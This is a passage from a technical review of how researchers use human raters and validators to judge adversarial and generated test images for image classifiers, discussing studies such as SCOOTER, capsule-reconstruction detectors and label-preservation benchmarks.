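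| GI-FGSM, which edits pixels | 19.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% |
| P2FA, which edits pixels | 11.5% |

People judged the latent attack's images to be modified about as often as those from GI-FGSM, even though a decoder trained on a large and varied collection of images had produced the latent attack's images. The study measures imperceptibility, not validity, and people may have recognised the objects in many of the images they called modified. The study is also small, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge.

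The participants did not see clean photographs that the VAE had only encoded and decoded, so some of what they noticed may have come from the VAE rather than the attack. By the study's measure of image quality, encoding and decoding alone changes a photograph by about 5% of the pixel range, and the full attack changes it by about 8%. Showing rebuilt clean images alongside the adversarial ones would separate the two effects.

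Validation is also circular when the same validator is used both to filter a generator's images and to evaluate them, as with the version of DeepXplore that discards every image DAIV rejects. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* uses PixelCNN++ as a second validator, but reports its results only for the three existing generators.

When a search produces many invalid images, the chance that a validator wrongly accepts at least one can be much higher than its error rate on a single image. Suppose a 30-step DeepXplore search produces an unreadable image at every step, and the VAE has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one wrong acceptance would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The true figure would differ because successive images in a real search resemble each other.

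A second, separately trained validator is useful as a control only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first validator's. The flow model, VAE and PixelCNN in the study by Nalisnick and colleagues all assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on, so their agreement would have been misleading. People therefore also need to judge a sample of the accepted images. The sample should be random, because the most convincing images are weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

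### When an attack can optimise the score

Once an attack can optimise a score, that score is no longer independent evidence that an image is valid. Its error rates were measured on images that nobody chose for their scores, so they may not hold for images selected to pass. This applies to reconstruction error, density and agreement between labels. Work on capsule networks partly answers the separate question of what the images that pass look like.

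In a *capsule network*, the last layer produces a list of numbers for each class. The overall magnitude of the numbers indicates how strongly the class is present, and the individual numbers describe features such as its pose. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the predicted class's list alone. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 3, the decoder works from the numbers for a 3, and the result usually doesn't match the image. The test flags an image when the difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold that rejects 5% of held-out clean images.

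Two other versions use ordinary convolutional networks. One rebuilds the image from features assigned to the predicted class, and the other from all the features in a late layer. The table gives the share of attack attempts that both produced the attacker's chosen label and passed the test.

| Classifier | MNIST, ordinary attack | MNIST, attack that also lowers the error | SVHN, ordinary attack | SVHN, attack that also lowers the error |
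|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 0% | 34% | 46% | 79% |
| Convolutional, predicted class only | 0% | 68% | 90% | 98% |
| Convolutional, all features | 0% | 71% | 86% | 99% |

On MNIST, a reconstruction test that had caught every successful attack missed many once the attack was designed to account for reconstruction error. Against the capsule network, however, this change reduced the attack's success rate at changing the label from 86% to 51%.

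Some of the images that passed the test had changed class. Qin and colleagues randomly sampled successful, undetected attacks on SVHN that aimed for the label "0". Many of the images from attacks on the capsule network had come to look like a 0, but this rarely happened with the convolutional networks. *DARCCC* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, shows the same pattern for clothing, where only the attacks on the capsule network produced images resembling the intended class, trousers. The original garment mattered too, since no shoe could be turned into trousers. In the later experiments on clothing, most attempts to change the label of an ankle boot failed, and those that succeeded changed it to sandal or sneaker.

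These observations rest on the researchers' own inspection, and Qin and colleagues note that some of the images remained ordinary adversarial images. A follow-up study, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), tested the effect with people. The new capsule network was also trained so that the rebuilt image received the same label as the input, and an attack had to pass three reconstruction-based detectors. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,500 images of house numbers, with five workers per image. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16/255.

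When attacks were prepared on a substitute network and transferred to the capsule network, people gave the attacker's intended label to 69.7% of the images that fooled the network and went undetected. The figure was 14.3% for transferred attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. Both figures may leave out ambiguous images, because the stated method counts only images that all five people labelled the same way. The 69.7% also covers only a minority of the transferred attacks, because just 29% to 37% of them fooled the capsule network and the detectors caught some of those. On CIFAR-10, the images did not reliably resemble the intended class, although they were harder to identify than clean ones.

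A 0 that has become an 8 is a changed input, not an adversarial image, so the test should accept it. But a low error does not show that the class has changed, because the convolutional networks also accepted many images that still looked like the original digit. Only human labels can distinguish these cases.

The same test also rejects valid images. Qin and colleagues applied it to a version of MNIST with alterations that do not seem to affect how well people read the digits. The capsule network mislabelled 92% of the low-contrast digits, 91% of those with inverted colours and 84% of those with added fog, and the test flagged virtually all of these errors. Used as a validator, it would therefore wrongly reject at least about the same percentages of these readable digits.

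### Controls for a reconstruction test

The controls below can reveal a faulty test before anyone uses it on adversarial images, but they do not replace human judgement of a random sample.

| Control | What to expect from a sound test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out clean images, scored by class | Each class has roughly the chosen false-alarm rate | Many rejections in one class suggest that the autoencoder has lost detail specific to it |
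| Pure static | The test rejects it | Low errors suggest that the autoencoder copies its input |
| Clean images with faint random noise, as large as the attack's changes | The test accepts those that people can still read | Rejections as frequent as for adversarial images suggest that the test responds to any change of that size |
| Several unrelated datasets | The test rejects them, including any that played no part in setting it up | Better scores than for clean images suggest that the score favours smooth or simple images |
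| Clean photographs with shuffled patches | Errors rise by more than the new edges explain | Similar errors suggest that the test checks texture but not arrangement |
| Images decoded from codes between and beyond those of clean images | Meaningless images have high errors | Low errors on meaningless images reveal extrapolation or blending between classes |
| A second model, trained separately and not used by the generator | It accepts most of the images that the first accepts | Frequent disagreement means that the verdict depends on the choice of model |

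## Running a visual inspection that can support a claim

Papers on adversarial images usually print a grid of a dozen or so results, chosen from hundreds or thousands of attacked images and shown next to the originals. The grid proves that the attack can produce such pictures, but not how often it does. If only one result in ten is convincing, an attack with 1,000 successes still leaves 100 convincing pictures to choose from. Readers also know that the pictures are altered, and the original beside each one helps them spot the edit and recognise the object. The grid therefore doesn't show what an unprepared viewer would see.

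For their SCOOTER study, Fazlija and colleagues generated thousands of images with published attacks. They found that two attacks that recolour photographs produced more glaring colours than the examples in the original papers. They suggest that the original researchers may have picked their best images, although the classifier in SCOOTER was also harder to fool, which could explain the difference.

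Choosing the pictures at random makes a grid more informative, but the grid is still a small sample. If all 16 pictures in a random grid are readable, up to 17% of the attack's results could still be unreadable, at 95% confidence. If all 100 pictures in a random sample are readable, that limit falls to 3%.

### Drawing the sample and choosing the raters

A proper study draws its images at random from all the attack's successes, before anyone has looked at them. It also reports the number of attempts. One attack in SCOOTER fooled the classifier with 241 of 2,966 photographs, so ratings of its results cover only those 241, which may be the photographs that needed the smallest edits.

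Clean images mixed in at random show how often raters call an untouched image modified or unreadable. The best clean images for this are the seeds of the sampled adversarial images, resized and compressed in the same way. Different raters should see a seed and its adversarial version, since anyone who sees both can compare them.

The number of raters needed per image depends on the claim. A few ratings on each of many images can give a good average for an attack, but a verdict on a single image needs several people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik and Sipper, 2026) measured how often people differ on hard cases, using 1,008 GAN-generated images on which pairs of classifiers confidently disagreed. A participant's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time.

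Suppose raters choose between two classes and each independently gives the more common answer 86% of the time. Two raters then disagree on 24% of the images. A majority vote gives the more common answer 95% of the time with three raters and 98% with five. In practice, raters disagree mostly on ambiguous images, where adding raters mostly confirms the ambiguity. That is still useful, because an image is valid only if people can label it confidently.

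Attention checks matter especially in studies of imperceptibility because people who click at random give clean and adversarial images the same average rating, which makes the attack look better than it is. Researchers also need to decide in advance how to handle disputed images. They can report the share of valid images twice, counting the disputed ones first as valid and then as invalid, instead of dropping them, as Riccio and Tonella did.

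Raters who judge validity should have as much time as they need, because a digit that takes three seconds to read is still readable. With a time limit, the study would also measure how quickly raters can read the digits.

### What each question measures

The wording of the question determines which property a study tests. The table uses the earlier example of a clear 5 whose black background has turned grey.

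| Question | What the answers measure | Verdict on the grey 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is this, if any? | Validity, and label preservation when compared with the seed's class | Valid and label-preserving |
| Could someone have written this? | Realism as handwriting | Realistic |
| Has someone modified this image? | Imperceptibility, if clean controls are included | Visibly modified |
| Which digit would a computer see? | How well people predict the classifier | None |

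People may answer the last question correctly even for a meaningless image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated machine labels, even for pictures that resembled television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and networks have in common. It reports that agreement fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. The remaining agreement in the earlier data seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Forcing people to choose a class in a validity study can produce similar guesses, so the study should also offer "none of these" and "I can't tell".

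Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, asked three annotators to name the main subject of 5,400 attacked images. The four options were the true subject, the attacker's target and two unrelated classes. The majority chose the true subject in 99.96% of cases. The target had not displaced the subject, but annotators had no way to report that the subject was badly distorted, and they were not asked whether the image looked edited.

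Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people only whether images had been edited. Each person saw ten photographs of birds in five versions: clean, and attacked with pixel changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the weakest changes but detected over 80% of the strongest. Although four in five images were altered, participants did not simply answer "perturbed" every time, since they would then have caught the weakest changes too. Seeing five versions of each bird may still have made the changes easier to spot.

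Bartoldson and colleagues used the same 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, and people still gave about 90% of the attacked images their original label. The two studies used different photographs and attacks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can notice most changes of this size and still recognise most of the images.

SCOOTER explicitly distinguishes modified images from unrecognisable ones. It instructs participants to rate a greyscale version of a colour photograph as modified, although anyone could still recognise what it shows.

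### SCOOTER's design and ratings

Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. Each photograph showed exactly one ImageNet class and had no obvious filter, watermark or other editing. They tested each of the six attacks with a separate group of people, for a total of 346 participants.

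Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. All had reported fluent English and normal colour vision, but they also had to pass a colour-vision test with five plates and a comprehension check, in which they had to identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. For the first attack, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people. 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Some who failed the colour test were probably inattentive, since many never chose the option for a plate with no digit.

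Each remaining participant rated 50 clean and 50 adversarial images, one at a time and without a time limit. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six attention checks appeared among the images. Three were heavily corrupted photographs, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two was excluded. Participants were paid £2.70 for a session of about 18 minutes. Testing one attack cost about £215, including payments to people who failed the checks.

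The table gives the average ratings, ordered by the gap between clean and adversarial images.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Success rate against the classifier | Clean images | Adversarial images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Steers a diffusion model towards a wrong class while keeping the original's content | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's latent space | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |
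| SemanticAdv | Shifts the hue and saturation | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
| DiffAttack | Alters a diffusion model's latent code | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation network | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with colours taken from real scenes | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |

Participants could tell the clean images from the adversarial ones for every attack. The gap between clean and adversarial images was smaller for SemanticAdv, the oldest and simplest method, than for two other colour attacks and one of the diffusion attacks.

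Fazlija and colleagues' results for six attacks suggest a trade-off between success rate and imperceptibility. The most successful attack had the lowest-rated adversarial images, the least successful had the highest-rated, and the rank correlation between success and rating is −0.83. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but these results don't support the paper's conclusion that success rate and imperceptibility are uncorrelated.

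The ratings do not rank the attacks by validity. ACA often redraws the whole picture and makes the main object abstract, while Natural Color Fool mostly changes colours. ACA's images look less modified on average, but people might find it easier to name the objects in Natural Color Fool's images.

### Testing whether the ratings are equivalent

A claim of imperceptibility needs evidence that the average ratings of clean and adversarial images are close. An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that they differ, so failing to find a difference does not support the claim. Suppose participants in a small study rate clean images 0.5 points higher on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap) of 0.3. The p-value is about 0.10, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Yet the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09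 to 1.09, so the true gap could be more than a full point. If a non-significant result counted as success, researchers could make an attack look imperceptible by recruiting fewer people.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is larger than a stated margin, and requires evidence against it. SCOOTER uses a margin of 0.2 points and a procedure called *two one-sided tests*. Let D be the average clean rating minus the average adversarial rating, and let s be the standard error of D. The two test statistics are

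t₁ = (D + 0.2) / s and t₂ = (D − 0.2) / s.

A sufficiently positive t₁ rules out adversarial images looking more real than clean ones by over 0.2 points, and a sufficiently negative t₂ rules out the reverse. The ratings count as equivalent only if both tests have p-values below 0.05. Ratings by the same person or of the same image tend to be similar, so Fazlija and colleagues estimate D and s with a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between images.

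AdvPP came closest of the six attacks, but its gap is D = 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106, more than five times the margin. It passes the first test easily, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³. It fails the second because D − 0.2 is 0.906, so t₂ is positive when it should be clearly negative, and the p-value rounds to 1.000. The other five attacks failed in the same way.

A failed equivalence test does not by itself prove that a difference exists, because the study may be too small. For all six attacks, however, the p-values show that the gap exceeds 0.2. The p-value for that claim is 1 minus the p-value of the second test, so it is below 0.001 for each attack.

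Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, optimised to fool several classifiers at once. Only 108 of its images fooled the robust classifier. Clean images averaged 0.487 and adversarial ones −0.518, a gap of about 1.0. The second test gave a p-value of 0.99985, again strong evidence that the gap exceeds the margin.

The two p-values for this attack also imply a standard error of roughly 0.2, about as large as the margin. At that size, even a measured gap of zero would give t₁ = 1 and t₂ = −1, and neither test would pass. Ratings of an imperceptible attack might vary less, but researchers should check beforehand that their study is large enough for such an attack to pass.

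The 0.2 margin is a convention. Fazlija and colleagues derived it by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 people from each of their first three studies and measuring how much the average clean rating varied. The widest range was 0.748 to 1.114, around an overall average of 0.921. The margin covers that variation, but it isn't based on how visible an edit can be before it matters in practice. The groups also overlapped heavily, because each contained 50 of the same 61 to 74 people, so the simulation understates how much entirely new groups would differ. A better margin would probably not change the verdicts, since AdvPP could pass only with one larger than 1.1.

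### How far SCOOTER's result reaches

Because the classifier resists small pixel changes, an attack usually has to make larger edits to fool it. The same attacks might produce more convincing images against an ordinary classifier. In the small study by Shaar and colleagues, for example, people judged 57% of DiffAttack's images to be original, although that study differed from SCOOTER in several other ways.

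Fazlija and colleagues tested the same adversarial images on four ordinary classifiers to see whether their choice of classifier had affected the result. Images that fooled more of the classifiers did not look consistently more or less modified. But all the images came from attacks on the robust classifier, so the test can't show how large the edits would be in attacks on an ordinary one.

The participants were also looking for edits. The advertisement read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions showed them typical edits, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. SCOOTER therefore measures what suspicious, briefly trained viewers can detect. People who saw the images without warning would probably notice less.

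Some of the differences participants noticed may not have come from the attack. With the study's settings, AdvPP generates images of 256 by 256 pixels and DiffAttack works at 224 by 224, while most clean photographs kept their original dimensions. Unless the display hid this difference, participants could have identified some adversarial images by their shape or sharpness. Clean photographs would be better controls if they were resized or passed through the same diffusion model without an attack.

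Ratings of clean images also depended on the adversarial images shown with them. Clean images averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 alongside the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but 0.72 alongside ACA and 0.59 alongside AdvPP. Participants in the ACA and AdvPP groups took over 8 seconds per image, compared with about 6 in the others. Convincing adversarial images apparently made people doubt the clean ones. Comparisons between attacks should therefore use the gap between clean and adversarial ratings from the same session. For example, SemanticAdv's adversarial images have a higher average rating than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

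An average rating can also hide a minority of excellent images. AdvPP's 241 images received about ten ratings each, enough to search roughly for such a minority. Natural Color Fool's images received fewer than two each, so the data can support an average for the attack but hardly any judgments about individual images.

The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Average ratings differed somewhat between age groups, but no group's averages came close to equivalence. The lack of specialist knowledge probably matters little for everyday photographs, but it can determine the result for medical images.

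### Expert raters

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether radiologists could recognise altered mammograms (breast X-rays). A GAN added cancerous-looking tissue to negative images and removed it from images of cancer. A diagnostic program had classified 363 of the original images correctly, but it reversed its diagnosis on the altered versions of 251 of them (69%).

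Five breast-imaging specialists, whose experience ranged from less than one year to 14 years, labeled each image real, not real or unsure. Individually, they identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Because experts can differ this much on the same images, the result of a study that relies on one expert may depend mostly on which expert was chosen.

The radiologists first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution. They then judged 100 more real images without knowing whether any were fake. Two recognised about 90% as real, while the other three did considerably worse. When half of the next 436 images were altered, all five recognised a larger share of the real ones, and the increase was statistically significant for four. One radiologist's share rose from 60% to 94%. In SCOOTER, by contrast, convincing fakes made people less sure of clean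 images. Practice may explain part of the radiologists' improvement, because the session with only real images always came first.

Zhou and colleagues then showed the radiologists 100 real images, each beside its altered version and a picture of the difference between the two. In the next test, two of the five radiologists were significantly worse at recognising real images, and the other three showed no significant change. Training can therefore make raters too suspicious, and researchers would miss this if they measured only how many fakes the raters caught.

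The radiologists did not have to make a diagnosis, so the study does not establish whether the altered images kept their class. The GAN deliberately changed the tissue on which a diagnosis depends. If it adds a convincing tumour to a healthy patient's scan and the program classifies the image as cancerous, that may be the correct label for the altered image. To find out, researchers would have to ask experts to diagnose each image as well as judge whether it looks real.

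### Brief viewing

People who see an image for only a fraction of a second make mistakes even on clean photographs, so small effects of an edit are easier to measure, as additional mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

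Elsayed and colleagues gave each of ten classifiers a filter that imitates how the eye blurs images away from the centre of vision. They then used the classifiers to design edits that pushed each photograph towards the other class in its pair. The edits changed pixels by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which was enough for people to notice. As a control, they turned the same edit upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the edit's strength but destroyed its alignment with the picture.

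Most participants were less accurate with the aligned edit than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, the aligned edits raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped ones.

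The aligned edits might only have hidden important details. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues included trials in which neither answer was correct, such as an aeroplane with an edit towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the edit's target class more than half the time, so the edit did more than make the picture harder to see.

These mistakes do not make the images invalid. Elsayed and colleagues chose edits small enough for people with unlimited time to recognise the original class, and they acknowledge that larger edits could have changed it. But hidden details may explain some of the errors. In an untimed test with cat and dog images, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with aligned edits and 8.9% with controls.

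Veerabadran and colleagues also found that adversarial edits influenced people's judgements, even without large edits or a time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given class, such as a cat. Even when the photograph showed something else, people chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, the average bias was about 3 to 7 percentage points, with pixel changes of 2 to 16 levels. This method can detect an influence far too weak to change what people would call the object, so a positive result is not evidence that an image is invalid.

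*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image edits designed with ordinary networks hardly changed the categories that people reported, while edits of similar size designed with robust, adversarially trained networks often did. Anyone studying attacks on a robust classifier therefore needs to check what the images show, even if the pixel changes are small.

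## Checking that the image still shows its original class

A readable image may no longer show its seed's class, so the classifier's unexpected answer may be right, as with the 5 redrawn as a clean 6. Most generators rely on the assumption that the seed's label still applies, and some studies comparing generators never test this. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* and acknowledged the assumption that small edits leave the label correct. Their four measures count failures or quantify how much images differ, and none involves asking a person what an image shows.

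Raters name the class they see without knowing the expected one, and the researcher compares their answer with both the seed's class and the classifier's output. The second comparison is needed because the classifier can still be wrong when the image no longer shows its original class. For example, if a 5 has been changed into a 6 and the classifier returns "2", the classifier has still made an error.

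### Readable images of another class

Riccio and Tonella asked their raters to choose a class, so the answers also show how often the generated images kept the seed's label. The seeds were all images of 5s or pizzas. In the table, the yield is the share of all generated images that both raters accepted as valid and that kept their label. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and confusion table.

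| Dataset | Generator | Valid images that kept their label | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 69 of 75 (92%) | 69% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 98 of 99 (99%) | 98% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 56 of 96 (58%) | 56% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 50 of 93 (54%) | 50% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 89 of 96 (93%) | 89% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 41 of 52 (79%) | 41% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 35 of 70 (50%) | 35% |
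| SVHN | Sinvad | 6 of 67 (9%) | 6% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 28 of 61 (46%) | 28% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 4 of 46 (9%) | 4% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 17 of 18 (94%) | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 19 of 20 (95%) | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 5 of 6 (83%) | 25% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100% |

On SVHN, people judged 90% of Sinvad's images valid, the second-best result of the five generators, but only 9% of the valid images still showed a 5. The rest showed other digits. On MNIST, people judged almost all the images from the two generators that alter latent codes valid, but over 40% no longer showed their original class. Changing a latent code can turn one well-formed digit into another, which faint pixel noise rarely does.

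DLFuzz's result on SVHN is harder to explain. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet half of its valid images lost their original label. The house numbers in SVHN are small, blurred and often next to other digits, so people may have misread some of the seeds too. Without ratings of the clean seeds, we can't tell how many labels were lost because of the noise.

### From attack success to true errors

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, by Maryam and three co-authors, measured label preservation for a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes teddy bear and pizza. All three models used the same search, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separately designed generators.

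For each task and model, the researchers produced 100 seeds and discarded those that the classifier already mislabelled. The search then made 25 randomly altered copies of a seed's code, decoded them, and scored each image x by

s(x) = p_expected(x) − max p_other(x),

the classifier's probability for the expected class minus its highest probability for any other. A negative score means that the image fools the classifier. The program kept the ten codes with the lowest scores, spliced pairs of them together, added random noise and repeated the process. It stopped at the first negative score or after 250 rounds.

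The size of the noise started at either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the range of the model's codes, and it doubled after every round without progress. The program kept every number in the code within the range observed for that model.

A total of 364 people took part, and two of them judged each image that fooled the classifier. Each person either chose a class for the image or marked it as outside the task. Each group of three numbers in the table shows how many images fooled the classifier, how many of those both people accepted as valid, and how many of the valid images also kept their label. The yield is the third number divided by the first.

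| Task | Model | Small steps | Yield | Large steps | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 4, 2, 2 | 50% | 99, 73, 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 8, 6, 5 | 63% | 96, 67, 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 44, 20, 6 | 14% | 87, 35, 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 33, 17, 7 | 21% | 66, 26, 8 | 12% |
| SVHN | GAN | 36, 11, 5 | 14% | 83, 30, 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 66, 26, 15 | 23% | 95, 22, 4 | 4% |
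| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 32, 17, 5 | 16% | 39, 12, 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 46, 21, 4 | 9% | 69, 22, 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 78, 47, 29 | 37% | 87, 54, 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14, 11, 9 | 64% | 14, 14, 9 | 64% |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85, 63, 23 | 27% | 85, 71, 23 | 27% |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 86, 79, 39 | 45% | 87, 82, 46 | 53% |
| Pizza | VAE | 25, 23, 21 | 84% | 25, 20, 15 | 60% |
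| Pizza | GAN | 87, 77, 36 | 41% | 99, 86, 44 | 44% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 71, 70, 65 | 92% | 73, 73, 63 | 86% |

With large steps on MNIST, the diffusion model produced a misclassified image from each of the 87 usable seeds, an attack success rate of 100%. People accepted 35 of the 87 images as valid (40%), and 12 of those 35 kept their label (34%). The yield is therefore 12 of 87, or about 14%. Counting every successful attack as a fault would overstate the 12 confirmed faults as 87. For pizza, the same model and step size produced 73 successful attacks. People accepted all 73 images as valid, and 63 kept their label, a yield of 86%.

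Of the 1,819 images that fooled a classifier across the whole study, people accepted 1,177 as valid, and 634 (35% of the 1,819) kept their label. The true share of errors may be a little higher, because this calculation leaves out readable images that lost their label but the classifier still got wrong.

No model was best on every task. The diffusion model did poorly on the digits, which are unlike the colour images it was originally trained on, but it produced the most true errors on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet tasks. With large steps on CIFAR-10, it produced 37 and the GAN produced 5, which is about seven times as many. The paper's text says 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the two numbers.

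Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation across the models. That is fair as an average, but there is at least one strong exception. On SVHN, the diffusion model's yield fell from 15 of 66 images with small steps to 4 of 95 with large ones, which is unlikely to be chance. On MNIST, however, the VAE produced 36 true errors with large steps and only 2 with small ones, because large steps fooled the classifier every time and small steps did so in only 4 of 99 attempts.

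The validity rates in this study look much worse than those of Riccio and Tonella, partly because the two studies treat disputed images differently. The earlier study dropped them before calculating validity. The benchmark divides by all the images that fooled the classifier, so each disputed image lowers the rate. 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images were valid by the first method and 67% by the second. Disputed images affect the yields in the two tables in the same way, but the studies still used different classifiers and seeds.

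The benchmark also does not establish whether an image lost its original class during the search or never showed it. The VAE's seeds came from labelled test images, but the GAN and the diffusion model generated theirs from scratch for a requested class, and the only check on the result was the classifier's prediction. Some seeds may have shown the wrong class before the search began. Showing raters the seeds as well would distinguish the two cases.

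### Ways to hold the label

Using a separate decoder for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, has practical drawbacks. Each decoder is trained on only a fraction of the data, and a task with a thousand classes needs a thousand decoders. A decoder that generates only typical 5s will also miss the unusual ones on which a classifier may fail.

A conditional GAN doesn't need separate decoders, but only 9 of the 43 valid images that the benchmark's conditional GANs generated on CIFAR-10 kept their label. Specifying the class evidently influences the image but doesn't guarantee that the image shows that class.

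A diffusion model can take the class from a text prompt instead. The guidance scale sets how closely the image follows the prompt, and higher values reduce variety and sometimes image quality. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 to create seeds and 1.4 during the search. By their description, the lower value makes the image follow the prompt less closely while the search is pushing it away from its class. A higher value might have preserved more labels, but they did not test this.

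*Truncation* moves a code towards the average code before decoding it:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w is the original code, w̄ the average, and ψ a number between 0 and 1. Lower values of ψ give more typical images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* tested this with a GAN that mixes the codes of two classes until the classifier changes its answer. On MNIST, its two assessors accepted 11 of 25 images as examples of their source class without truncation, and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. The accepted images also became more alike, with the average perceptual distance between them falling by about a fifth. With so few images, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 24% to 65% without truncation and 59% to 93% with it. At ψ = 0.5, the number of accepted images fell back to 17.

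*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* introduces HyNeA, which leaves a diffusion model unchanged and trains a small extra network for each image. The training rewards a wrong label from the classifier and penalises pixel differences from the starting image, which discourages large changes such as a new pose or background. The method requires access to the classifier's gradients.

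In a study with 20 raters, people still saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images. The figure was 29% for Mimicry, which mixes GAN codes, and 46% for GIFTbench, the diffusion-based generator from the benchmark. HyNeA and Mimicry each contributed 20 images, but GIFTbench contributed only four, so its figure is weak evidence. Raters were asked whether an instance of a named class was present, and naming the class may have made them more willing to see it.

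### Edits that leave the object alone

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that describes a photograph in words and prompts a language model to identify details that could change without affecting the label. The language model then rewrites the description, for example from "a yellow bird on a twig" to "a blue bird on a twig". A diffusion model generates the new image from this description and the outlines in the original photograph. The program never uses the classifier under test, so nothing pushes the edit towards another class.

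Five people judged each of 300 randomly chosen ImageNet edits, and an answer counted only if at least four agreed. They judged that one image no longer showed its original class, so 99.7% still did. That rate is far higher than in any large sample from the latent searches, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the 300 images included many that the classifier had labelled correctly, while people in the benchmark saw only images it had misclassified.

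Class-changing edits can be much more common among recorded failures than among all edits, because a good classifier gives a changed image its new label, which the test counts as a failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edits turn the object into something else, and the classifier correctly labels what 99% of the edited images now show. It gives about 10 changed images their new label and makes about 10 real errors. About half of the recorded failures are then false, although 99% of the edits kept the original class. The rate among recorded failures is therefore the one that matters to a tester.

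Baresi and colleagues also measured this, using 100 edits that the classifier ResNet18 had mislabelled. People judged 82.7% of them valid. The two results conflict. ResNet18 mislabelled 53% of the edited images, so if 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all edits should be invalid. A random sample of 300 should then contain about 28 invalid edits, rather than one. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, but a difference in wording might, since the paper mentions two types of question. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 82.7% is the safer estimate of the yield.

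An edit that leaves the main object alone can still change other parts of the scene. The same program edited driving scenes, where the classifier must label every pixel. People agreed on 13 scenes that had contained pedestrians, and two of these no longer showed the pedestrians after the edit.

### Images with no single true label

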